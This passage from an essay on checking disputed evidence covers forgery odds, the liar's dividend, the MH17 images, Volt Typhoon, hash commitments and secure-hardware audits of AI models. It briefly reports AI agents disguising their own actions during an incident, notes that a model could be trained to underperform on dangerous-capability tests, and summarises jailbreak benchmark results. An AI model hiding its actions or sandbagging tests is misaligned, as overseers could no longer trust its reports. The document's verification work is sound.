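The last column shows a less obvious effect of easy forgery, which is that the absence of a document becomes weaker evidence of guilt. When forgeries are rare, a party that produces nothing looks guilty, because most innocent parties would have produced something. As forgery becomes more common, both the document and its absence become less informative, and in the bottom row neither is evidence either way.

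The starting odds matter too. If other evidence had already brought the chance of innocence down to 10%, a document with a ratio of 16 would raise it to 64%, and one with a ratio of 2 would raise it only to 18%.

Nobody has measured how often guilty parties forge documents, but the rate probably depends on how much work forgery takes, and AI has greatly reduced that work. In January 2026 an anonymous Reddit user, supposedly a software engineer at a food delivery company, wrote that the company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and hid well-paid orders from those who would accept bad ones. The post got 86,000 upvotes. When Casey Newton of Platformer asked for proof, the user sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and, the next day, an 18-page technical paper full of charts and formulas.

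Newton writes that the paper fooled him at first. For most of his career, such a document would have seemed credible largely because few people would have spent so long making one just to trick a reporter. Now an AI model can produce one within minutes.

Newton exposed the hoax with several ordinary checks. Google's Gemini detected a hidden watermark in the badge, which showed that a Google AI tool had generated or edited most or all of the picture. A former engineer at a ridesharing company told him that companies don't write such documents. The paper also backed up every claim in the original post, even those unrelated to its subject. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the user said goodbye and later deleted his account. None of these checks required Uber's internal records, but a more careful forger could have used a tool without a readable watermark and written a paper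 that backed up fewer of the post's claims.

The forger in this case was the accuser, but the companies he might have meant faced the same difficulty as an accuser with secret records. Uber Eats and DoorDash denied doing what he described. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, said he would fire anyone who thought it acceptable, according to Fortune (2026). To prove its denial, a company would probably have had to let somebody examine the software that assigns its orders.

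### How well people and AI models spot fakes

A check that catches most forgeries can restore much of a document's value. Suppose guilty parties forge documents 40% of the time, and a check catches nine forgeries in ten while passing all genuine documents. Only 4% of guilty parties then get a forgery through. Innocent parties go from being twice as likely as guilty ones to produce an accepted document to being 20 times as likely. If guilt and innocence seemed equally likely beforehand, a document that passes makes innocence 95% likely.

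Unaided people do much worse. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed each of 136 people without forensic training 20 pictures of the kind litigants submit in consumer disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food. Half were real photographs and half were AI-made. When "unsure" answers are excluded, participants accepted 34.6% of the fakes and rejected 35.8% of the real photographs. They did worst with genuine receipts, rejecting 51.3% of them.

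With those error rates, a document that one such person accepted would have a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 instead of 2, which puts the probability of innocence at 79%. A document that the person rejected would have a ratio of about 1.1, so it would hardly count against the accused. This is because innocent parties produce documents more often than guilty ones, which roughly cancels out the effect of the rejection.

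Tan and colleagues also tested four AI models. None rejected any of the 200 real photographs, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from the generator whose images were hardest to detect. A warning from such a model therefore deserves attention, but a pass is very weak evidence that a photograph is real. These results may not carry over to server logs, which have no lighting or texture to examine. A forged log has to agree with the records of other machines, though, and checking it against them may be a better test than anything in a photograph.

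### When someone exposes a forgery

An exposed forgery can be strong evidence of guilt, but it isn't proof, because an innocent party may also forge evidence, for example to replace a lost record or hide some other embarrassment. If guilty parties forge ten times as often as innocent ones, and investigators are equally good at catching both, an exposed forgery raises a 50% probability of guilt to 91% (10/11).

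This calculation assumes that the accused made the fake. Supporters, pranksters and foreign propagandists can also make one, without knowing whether the accused is guilty. Suppose a guilty party forges evidence in 10% of cases and an innocent one in 1%, and that other people sometimes make fakes too. The table gives the probability of guilt when a fake is discovered and nobody knows who made it, again starting from even odds.

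| Chance that an unrelated person makes a fake | Chance of a fake if the accused is guilty | Chance of a fake if the accused is innocent | Probability of guilt once a fake appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% | 91% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 2.0% | 85% |
| 10% | 19% | 10.9% | 64% |
| 30% | 37% | 30.7% | 55% |

The bottom row is probably the most realistic for a dispute that millions of people follow, and in that case the forgery is almost worthless as evidence of guilt. It could even be evidence of innocence, because an enemy of the accused might plant a clumsy forgery to be caught, and would have more reason to do so when the real evidence against the accused was weak. Readers therefore have to ask who made the forgery before they ask what it implies, which is a separate attribution problem.

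### The altered MH17 images

Whoever made a piece of counter-evidence is easier to identify when a party publishes it under its own name. Four days after Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 came down in eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, Russia's Defence Ministry presented satellite photographs at a press conference. According to Bellingcat's *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defence* (2015), the ministry said they showed two Ukrainian Buk missile launchers within firing range of the aircraft on the day of the crash.

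Bellingcat examined two of the six photographs and concluded that their dates were false. It also found signs of digital editing, DW reported, and considered editing highly probable in the picture of the two launchers. On Arms Control Wonk, the arms-control researchers Dill, Lewis and colleagues agreed that somebody had altered the clouds in one image. They thought somebody had also modified the launchers in the other, which made it "totally unreliable as evidence". They could not say whether the editor had sharpened launchers that were really there or added them to an empty field.

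A separate comparison was easier for outsiders to judge. Another pair of Russian images appeared to show that a launcher present at a Ukrainian site on 14 July was gone by 17 July. Bellingcat obtained a commercial satellite image of the site taken within 36 minutes of the time on the ministry's second picture. Toler, writing for Bellingcat, reports that the two images were inconsistent. Readers needed no special software to compare them, and the satellite company had no part in the dispute.

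The ministry chose to present these images, so an unrelated prankster is very unlikely to have been responsible for them. But the alterations did not show who had fired the missile, because a government might doctor an image to conceal its own guilt, to protect an ally or to strengthen a case it already believed. Investigators still had to establish responsibility from other evidence. Dill and colleagues note that the ministry had also accused Ukraine's security service, on 1 August 2014, of presenting "hastily doctored evidence".

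### Forgeries in disputes over AI incidents

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a party to a dispute over an AI incident responding with forged logs or test results. This doesn't show that it has never happened, because a successful forgery would go undetected.

The closest known case concerns two leaks at Anthropic in spring 2026. Lead Stories' *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code* (2026) describes a false statement that circulated on Reddit in the company's name in early April. It claimed that Anthropic had staged both the exposure of nearly 3,000 internal documents and the publication of its programming tool's source code. But an Anthropic spokesperson had already told Fortune (2026) that the documents became accessible through "human error" in setting up a content management system.

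Anyone could have written the false statement, especially around April Fools' Day. A suspicious reader might have guessed that it came from Anthropic, because it made an embarrassing mistake look like a clever exercise. In disputes about AI agents, the agent itself is another possible forger. Some of OpenAI's agents disguised their own actions in the July 2026 incident, apparently without any person asking them to.

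### The Volt Typhoon reports

An accused party can also produce counter-evidence by misreading real experts. In May 2023, the United States and four allies accused Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, of hacking critical infrastructure. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) responded with three reports in 2024. The last, CVERC (2024), called the affair "a political farce written, directed and acted by the U.S. federal government".

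CVERC argued that the real attacker was a criminal ransomware gang called Dark Power. It relied on reports by two security companies, Trellix and ThreatMon, which listed a sample of the gang's software. CVERC linked this sample to internet addresses used by Volt Typhoon. ThreatMon later removed some of these indicators from its report. CVERC, citing an anonymous source inside ThreatMon, said intelligence agencies had manipulated the company into doing so. In Global Times' *US company revises evidence after truth about 'Volt Typhoon' revealed by China* (2024), CVERC researchers presented the change as an attempt to cover up the evidence.

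ThreatMon's chief technology officer, Gökhan Yüceler, called the allegation "entirely false and baseless" in The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*. He said the company had removed the indicators because later analysis suggested they might be wrong, and that its research did not support a connection between the two groups. Trellix also said CVERC had used its work to support a false conclusion.

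CVERC also treated careful wording as a contradiction. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had warned that Volt Typhoon was exploiting flaws in network equipment, including Ivanti Connect Secure. The security company Mandiant had written that it had "not directly observed" the group successfully break into that product. The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research* explains that CVERC presented this as a disagreement, although Mandiant was only describing what it had seen itself.

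Misquotation is relatively easy to answer, because the original is public and the expert can object. Trellix and ThreatMon both objected within three days of CVERC's July report. Unnamed sources are harder to answer. TechRadar's *Volt Typhoon is actually a CIA asset, China claims* notes that CVERC cited more than 50 cybersecurity experts without naming any. SentinelOne's *China's Influence Ops* found no new evidence in the third report.

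The misquotations make CVERC's reports unreliable, but they don't prove that China directed Volt Typhoon. The most striking later evidence on that question is also secret. Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials acknowledged the attacks at a private meeting with Americans. The report's sources were unnamed, and the officials' remarks were ambiguous, though most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. Readers who reject CVERC's anonymous insider have the same reason to be cautious here. The American account has more support, however, including published reports on Volt Typhoon by several security companies.

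### Does calling real evidence fake work?

The easiest response to an accusation is to deny it, which requires no documents. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that a guilty party gains by calling real evidence fake when fakes are common. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians gain this benefit. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults, of whom 11,820 read about a politician's offensive or embarrassing remark and 3,467 watched a video of it. The remarks were real, and the four politicians were no longer active.

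Most participants then saw either no response or an invented statement in which the politician called the story false. One version of the statement stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents. The table shows how much each version raised support for the politician compared with no response. Effects are given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. Political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

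| Experiment | Evidence | Claim that nobody knows what is true | Claim that opponents are responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021, 2,503 people | Text | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| February 2021, same sample | Video | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| November 2022, 4,432 people | Text | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| November 2022, same sample | Video | No significant effect | +0.14 |
| Four experiments combined | Text | +0.17 | +0.21 |

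In the first experiment, 44% of people who read only the story said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who also read a false denial. The denials did not consistently make people disbelieve the story. In the one experiment with a clearer question about belief, the share who thought the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%, but there was no significant change in the earlier experiments.

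It is also uncertain how much calling a story "fake" helps beyond denying it. In another experiment, with 2,996 people, a claim of misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may give some credit to anyone who denies a story.

These results are worrying for AI disputes because the public usually learns about an incident from text, such as a company's summary of its logs. But Schiff and colleagues tested denials by politicians accused of offensive remarks, not by companies accused of hacking, and participants read each denial straight after the story. When they added a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim, the gain in support disappeared.

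Video may protect the accuser less than it did in 2021. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine video of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or falsely claimed that the video was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 when they lied and about 3.0 when they apologised. People who read the lie were also more likely to think somebody had manipulated the video.

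That is a large difference, but Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician said nothing. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so it may have lowered the scores more than the lie raised them. The researchers estimated that the belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference.

Fakes can also damage trust in genuine evidence even when they are clearly labeled. In a study of 100 people by Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (*Seeing Is Not Believing*, 2026), those who first watched labeled AI-made videos later doubted authentic videos more than a group that had watched only authentic ones. A fake can also keep its influence after it is exposed. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), most participants relied on a fake video when judging a person's guilt, even after a specific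 warning that it was fake. Some did so despite believing the warning, though the way the researchers framed the task may partly explain this.

In court, claiming that a recording is fake can help a party even if the judges don't believe it, because the other side may have to spend time and money showing that the recording is genuine, or reveal how they got it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes this point about the International Criminal Court.

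### What the accuser can do

The most useful precaution is for a developer to routinely publish a hash commitment for each day's logs, before any dispute arises. This is the kind of short code that Anthropic gave for some unpatched flaws. If a rival later produces a different version of the logs, a neutral party can check which one matches the code. A match shows that the record existed when the code was published, not that it was accurate, so a commitment made before an accusation is much stronger evidence than one made afterwards.

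The accuser can also publish where the record came from and who has handled it since. For a log, this includes the type of system that produced it, when it was copied and who could have edited it. Much of this is harmless to release even when the log is not. An accuser that corrects its report should add a dated note explaining why. This makes it harder for an opponent to invent a reason, as CVERC did for ThreatMon's changes.

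Digital signatures, which let software check a file's provenance, can make unsigned files less credible, even genuine ones. If 30 of 100 recordings are fake and the owners of the 70 genuine ones sign 90% of them, only seven of the 37 unsigned recordings are genuine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that, at those rates, an unsigned recording has only a 69% chance of being genuine even after it passes a strong detector. A developer that signs most of its logs should expect people to distrust the rest, and should explain any missing signatures before an opponent points them out.

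When the two sides have conflicting records, a neutral party can compare the originals. Experts who examined the MH17 images recommended that Russia give the originals to the international Joint Investigation Team, according to StopFake. In an AI dispute, the neutral party could, for example, check only whether the accused's log and the developer's log agree about a single hour, and publish the answer without describing anything else in either log. A party that refuses such a limited comparison without giving a good reason makes its own version less believable.

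If no neutral party is available, the accuser can release just enough of its record to contradict one clear detail in the forgery. The risk is that the forger learns the true detail and corrects the next version. The accuser is safer choosing a detail the forger cannot take back, such as a date it has already repeated in public, and releasing all planned corrections at once.

An accuser that exposes a forgery should publish that finding separately from the accusation, rather than present it as proof that the accusation was right. It should also give its grounds for saying who made the forgery. If it can't identify the maker, the exposure removes a piece of the defence but adds almost nothing to the case against the accused, so the accusation still depends on the evidence that supported it before the forgery appeared.

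## Publishing dangerous evidence so that others can check it

The logs that would let others detect a forgery may also contain a working attack, so whoever holds them needs a way to have the claim checked without giving attackers anything new.

It helps to first separate the dangerous parts of the evidence from the rest. The record of a hacking test might include the task, the number of attempts, the success rate, an older model's score, the prompts and the exploit code. Only the prompts and the exploit code are likely to help an attacker, so the holder can publish everything else immediately. The table lists the options for the dangerous parts, roughly from most to least open.

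| Option | What others can check | Main risk | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Nearly everything | The holder can't take it back | Attackers can already get the same thing elsewhere |
| Release after a fix | Nearly everything, but later | The deadline slips, or users don't install the fix | The danger ends when somebody repairs something |
| Redaction with stated reasons | Whether the visible parts support the claim | The gaps hide a mistake | Only a few passages are dangerous |
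| Aggregate results | Whether the totals are consistent and plausible | The totals hide a poor method | Single items are dangerous but the count isn't |
| Tiered access | Nearly everything, for vetted readers | Leaks, or a biased choice of readers | Specialists need the details for their own work |
| Hash commitment | Later, that the document hasn't changed | It proves almost nothing until the holder opens it | The document can come out eventually |
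| Machine-attested test | Which program and model produced a score | Insecure hardware or a weak test | The model and the questions are both secret |

### Full release and release after a fix

Full release is the most convincing option because critics can repeat the work. Before choosing it, the holder of the evidence should ask what the material would add to what an attacker can already get. A log containing an exploit that anyone can already download adds very little. If the holder isn't sure, it should wait, since it can still publish later.

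Publishing after a fix suits evidence that will eventually stop being dangerous. Security researchers usually report a software flaw privately to its maintainers and publish the details after a deadline. This works less well for jailbreaks, because a developer can block one on its own service but not on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It doesn't work for the recipe for a toxin, because no fix can make the recipe safe to publish.

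A patched flaw stays dangerous until users install the patch, which takes time. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for known flaws from little more than public identifiers, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. If attackers can do the same, users have less time to update, so it is reasonable to wait some weeks after the patch is released before publishing the details.

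The holder should announce one clear deadline. In June, Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, pointed out that Anthropic's policy gave two. Anthropic promised in one passage to publish details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was sooner, but said in another that it would generally wait 45 days after a patch. The policy also allowed 14-day extensions and broader exceptions. Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that were past the 90-day mark, and 168 more were due to reach it within a month. The policy may have allowed all these delays, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it did. A better policy would specify what starts the countdown, what can stop it and where the holder will announce an extension.

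Waiting also gives others time to find the same flaws. By September, according to Garrity, Anthropic had revealed 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. The patches support Anthropic's claim that the flaws were real, but a late report does little to show that its model found them first.

### Redaction and the H5N1 papers

Redaction works best when only a few passages are dangerous and the rest still supports the claim. It also requires a way to get the redacted passages to people who need them, as a dispute over two influenza papers showed.

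In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The H5N1 virus they worked on had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from person to person. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that Science and Nature publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

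Some researchers had good reason to want those details, for example to watch for the same mutations in wild viruses, but nobody had set up a system for deciding who could have them. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that no such system could be ready soon, and they favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

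During the delay, the public argued about experiments without being able to read a full account of them. Many people thought Fouchier had made a virus that spread easily through the air and killed the animals that caught it that way. He said in February that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. A holder who redacts a document should therefore leave in the facts that limit the danger as well as those that show it.

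The publisher should also label each gap with its length, a specific reason (such as "unpatched flaw" or "customer's messages"), and a date for reconsidering the gap. Readers can then see whether the reason fits the surrounding text.

Sometimes the holder of the evidence can rewrite a passage in more abstract terms instead of removing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of a risk report left out or redacted too much. The model's review was mostly favourable, but it included the objection that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents about model alignment when a more abstract account would have been possible. The advice was sensible, though a developer's own model is no substitute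 for an independent reviewer. Anthropic published the objection, so readers at least know that something important is missing.

### How the "type H" error lasted

Withholding details also makes mistakes last longer. In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported in the Journal of Infectious Diseases that bacteria from an infant with botulism made a new toxin, which they called type H, and that existing antitoxins did not work properly against it. Because somebody might use the gene sequence to make the toxin, they withheld it until an effective antitoxin was available.

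Other laboratories eventually got to study the bacteria and the sequence. In June 2015, about 20 months after the alarming claim was made, Susan Maslanka and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the toxin was a hybrid with regions resembling types A and F. The existing type A antitoxin neutralised it.

The claim that no antitoxin worked was the main reason for the secrecy, and the secrecy made it harder to discover that the claim was wrong. Barash and Arnon's decision was probably reasonable given what they believed in 2013. Other laboratories also needed the bacteria, so the missing sequence was not the only cause of the delay. But an error generally lasts longer when fewer people can look for it. If each laboratory with the material has a 5% chance per month of finding the mistake, the average wait is 20 months with one laboratory and about two and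 a half months with ten working independently (1 / (1 − 0.95¹⁰)).

The holder can get much of this benefit without publishing anything, by immediately sending the material to a competent laboratory that had no part in the work and asking it to test the specific claim that justifies the secrecy. For software flaws, that claim is usually the severity rating. The maintainers who reviewed Claude's findings agreed with its high severity ratings far less often than Anthropic's first sample had suggested, so asking some of them early would have been useful.

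### Aggregate results and the MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems, publishes totals from its jailbreak tests but restricts access to the prompts. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, first as written and then reworked using known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The researchers withheld the exact prompts, the reusable templates, the code and the detailed settings, but kept the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. They kept the attacks secret because the prompts could help attackers, and because developers could tune their models to resist those particular prompts, which would spoil the test.

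The models are public, so outsiders can do a partial check by trying other published jailbreaks on them and seeing whether unsafe answers increase by a similar amount. But they can't judge whether MLCommons chose a fair set of requests and techniques.

Readers would need to see the prompts and answers to explain some of the results. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than before. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may really be robust, may not have understood the reworked prompts, or may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The automated judges may also have made mistakes.

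Maple and colleagues disclose several weaknesses, which makes the totals more useful. They excluded one of their twelve attacks because the judges could not assess it properly. They also report that AI judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, so a reader can tell, even without seeing an answer, that the published rates may be too high.

They also consulted industry partners and others about what to publish. Such people are well placed to judge which details are dangerous, but some may also have a stake in how robust AI models appear. A holder of evidence who takes such advice could publish who asked for each omission.

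MLCommons' general safety test uses another method that a holder of dangerous evidence could copy. It has more than 24,000 prompts per language, divided into a public practice set and a private official set. The practice set shows readers what kind of prompts the test contains, while the official set stays useful. Readers can assume that the hidden prompts are similar only if the tester divided the prompts at random.

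Totals are less convincing when readers aren't told how to check them. After Anthropic's first progress report on Project Glasswing, Schneier wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" that he didn't understand, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem". He may have mistaken an innocent backlog for something suspicious, but he couldn't check without those details.

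### Tiered access for AI-designed toxins

For *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), a team led by researchers at Microsoft arranged the kind of access that was missing in the H5N1 dispute. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences. The team used AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, and existing screening software missed many of them. The team worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing. After the fix, the screening software caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work. The team used other software to predict which variants were most likely to work and did not make the proteins.

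The researchers gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent non-profit organisation. IBBIS holds the material in tiers by level of hazard, reviews each application for access and has successful applicants sign a usage agreement. Microsoft funded an endowment to pay for this. Under the arrangement, the restrictions can be relaxed if the material becomes less dangerous, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

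A holder that chooses its own readers can turn away critics. Letting a third party with its own reputation choose them reduces this problem, but doesn't remove it if the holder pays the third party every year. An endowment is better because the money doesn't depend on future decisions. The third party should publish how many people applied and how many it accepted. Its confidentiality terms should cover the dangerous details but leave readers free to say that they disagree with the paper.

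Few people should have access to the most sensitive tier. If each of 50 readers independently had a 1% chance of leaking the material in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. Someone holding the logs of an AI incident might show the complete logs to a few security specialists at affected companies, give a larger group of researchers a version without credentials or customers' names, and publish the timeline.

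### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always produces the same code, and changing a single comma produces a completely different code. With a good function, nobody can work out a file's contents from its code alone or find two different files that share a code. Someone who holds a document can therefore publish its code without revealing the document, and can't later swap the document for another.

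1. The holder finishes the document and adds a long random value to it.
2. The holder runs the whole file through a standard hash function, such as SHA-512.
3. The holder publishes the code somewhere it can't edit afterwards, and keeps the file safe.
4. When it is safe to do so, the holder releases the exact file, including the random value.
5. Anyone can run the same function on the file and compare the result with the code published earlier.

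The place of publication matters because a holder that can edit the posted hash can replace it. Kalzumeus' *Dropping hashes* recommends comparing the file with a hash posted where nobody can change it. A holder could also send the hash to several newspapers or rival companies and ask each to keep a copy.

The random value is necessary because a hash hides a document only if nobody can guess its contents. Suppose a developer commits to the sentence "The model succeeded in N of 1,000 attempts", with the real number in place of N. A reader can write out all 1,001 versions, hash them on a laptop in less than a second and see which one matches. MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, warns of a similar problem with short passwords. If a system hashes them without adding a random value, called a salt, an attacker may recover them from a precomputed table.

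With a secret random value of 256 bits, the reader would have to try 2²⁵⁶ possibilities for each version of the sentence, far more than any computer could manage. The holder must keep the value secret until it releases the document, because a reader who knew it could add it to each of the 1,001 sentences and find the match as easily as if there were no random value. A password system can store its salt openly because the salt is mainly there to make precomputed tables useless.

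*Hashmarks* proposes a related method for testing dangerous knowledge. Experts write questions and publish hashes of the correct answers, so that other people can check whether they or a model already know an answer without learning it from the test. The question serves as the salt, and the hash function is deliberately slow to hinder guessing. Somebody could still use the public question to test a short list of likely answers, so the method would be a poor choice for multiple-choice questions.

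### Anthropic's commitments

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published 15 hash commitments to reports and exploits for flaws that it could not yet describe. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with the document no later than 135 days after Anthropic reported the flaw. On 17 July, Anthropic's post still showed all 15 hashes and none of the documents. That was 101 days after the announcement, so Anthropic had not necessarily missed a deadline. Documents for flaws it had already reported when it published the post were due by 20 August at the latest.

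Anthropic's later ledger is much larger, with 7,349 commitments listed on 2 November. The ledger did not include a total for how many Anthropic had opened. The closest figures are VulnCheck's counts of findings marked as fixed, which were 202 in September and 217 in November. If those findings are the opened commitments, Anthropic had opened about 7% of the 2,736 entries in the September ledger and 3% of those in the November ledger.

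Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an opened entry and lists what each hashed document contains. The list does not include a random value. This is probably harmless for most entries, because nobody is likely to guess a long technical description word for word. But Anthropic records unknown fields as empty, and an entry with little text would be easier to guess. A random value would make such entries harder to guess and would be easy to add.

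Anthropic says it never removes a hash from the ledger, even when it withdraws a finding. This is a good rule because it lets readers count the withdrawals. In September Garrity found 245 withdrawn entries, more than the 202 marked as fixed. Anthropic says its reasons for withdrawing entries include duplicates of known issues and edits that give a document a new hash, so some withdrawals may have nothing to do with errors. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, the entry shows only its hash and date, so readers can't tell how many of the 245 were false alarms.

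Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and it can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the code or listed it publicly. Only a copy that someone else saved can show that a code was public on a given day.

### What a commitment leaves open

A document can match its code and still be wrong. In a footnote to the April post, Anthropic acknowledged that the files behind its codes "could be empty". If a developer misread its own logs in May and published a code for a document containing that mistake, the document would still match the code when the developer released it in December.

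A commitment also doesn't show that the holder committed to everything. A developer could run 100 tests, commit to the 20 most flattering results and later open all 20. It can make this kind of selection harder by publishing a numbered list of the tests before running them, then committing to a result for every number, including failures and cancelled runs. Daily commitments to logs help in the same way, because a missing day is obvious.

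Holders with very long logs can use a hash tree. The holder hashes every record, hashes the resulting codes together in pairs, and repeats this until only one code is left, which it publishes. To reveal one record out of a million, it releases the record and about 20 intermediate codes, from which anyone can recalculate the published code. The other records stay hidden, provided that each has its own random value. This would let a developer prove that a line was in a log without releasing the attack recorded elsewhere in it.

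### Opening a random sample

A holder with too many dangerous documents to release can open some of them at random. Suppose it has committed to 1,000 findings, opens 50 chosen at random, and competent people confirm that all 50 are real. If a share f of the findings were false, the chance of drawing 50 real ones would be about (1 − f)⁵⁰. This chance falls to 5% when f is 5.8%. A reader can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than about 6% of the 1,000 are false. (An exact calculation, which allows for drawing from only 1,000 findings, gives a limit of 56 false ones.)

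The next table gives the same kind of limit for other results, treating the total number of findings as very large.

| Findings opened at random | Number found to be false | Highest false share, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 50 | 3 | 15% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

If the claimant chooses which 50 findings to open, checking them doesn't show whether the rest are real. A claimant with 50 real findings and 950 false ones could open only the real ones and get a perfect score.

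The claimant therefore has to publish the commitments first and let somebody else randomly choose which findings to open. A simple way is to number the findings and announce a formula that will make the choice using the winning numbers of a future national lottery. The announcement must also state how many findings will be opened and what counts as "real". Otherwise the claimant could keep drawing until it got a good sample, or describe a harmless bug as a success. If the claimant refuses to open a chosen finding, that finding should count as false.

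Anthropic's opened findings can't support a calculation like the one above because they aren't a random sample. Anthropic opens a finding when the disclosure window closes, and the findings known to be opened are ones that somebody has fixed. Maintainers are more likely to fix real flaws than imaginary ones, so the opened findings probably include a higher share of real flaws than the rest.

Anthropic could still arrange a random draw. If some of the chosen flaws were unpatched, an outside reviewer could examine them privately and publish only the number confirmed. The result would apply only to the committed findings, not to the more than 30,000 others that Anthropic claims.

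### Tests inside secure hardware

Sometimes each side has something it can't show the other. A developer won't hand over a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a government tester won't hand over its questions about weapons. In principle, secure hardware could run the test while keeping both secret.

1. Both sides read and approve the test program.
2. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the tester sends the encrypted questions, to a protected part of a computer called a trusted execution environment. The design is meant to keep even the computer's owner from looking inside.
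3. The hardware computes hashes of the program and the model, and the program runs the test.
4. The hardware releases only the agreed result, with a digital signature covering the score and the hashes. It signs with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
5. Readers check the signature and compare the model's hash with one that the developer has published for its released model.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran ordinary benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, in such an environment. The prototype shows that the basic method works. A leading model is harder to test this way because it usually runs on many chips at once. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025), the protection available on AI chips did not yet cover work spread across several of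 them, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

Petrie and colleagues propose a stronger version. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip does, and the enclosure would erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it. The design would be public, so rival governments could inspect it. Such a device could certify that a model scored below an agreed limit without revealing the exact score. The device is still only a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

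The most important requirement is that the computer be secure against its owner, who may be the developer whose claim is in question. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. In October 2025 academic researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a machine extract signing keys from current Intel and AMD processors. Anyone with such a key can sign a false result. Until the hardware improves, a neutral party should probably keep the machine.

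A genuine signature identifies the model that was tested, but it doesn't show that customers get the same model unless the public service also runs on hardware that can certify which model is running. A developer could also repeat a test and publish only the best result, so the signed statement should include the number of runs, taken from a counter that the developer can't reset.

The hardest problem is that the test itself may be poor. Scher and Thiergart write that the science of evaluating models is still at an early stage, so secure hardware may certify a score that means very little. A developer could also train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues call guarding against this "a very difficult open problem". Hardware might show that no such training took place, but it would be hard to do this without revealing how the developer trains its models.

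### Using several methods at once

Most holders will need more than one of these methods. For its June comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models, for example, Anthropic could have published each model's number of attempts and success rate on the same day, since neither would help an attacker. It could have committed to the prompts, test code and transcripts with a hash tree, and let someone else draw a random sample of transcripts for a reviewer to read. It could also have given government testers access to everything.

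A holder of evidence can redact a document or arrange vetted access after a dispute has begun, but it should commit to its logs every day before any dispute starts, which takes very little time.

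## Letting an outside reviewer see what the public cannot

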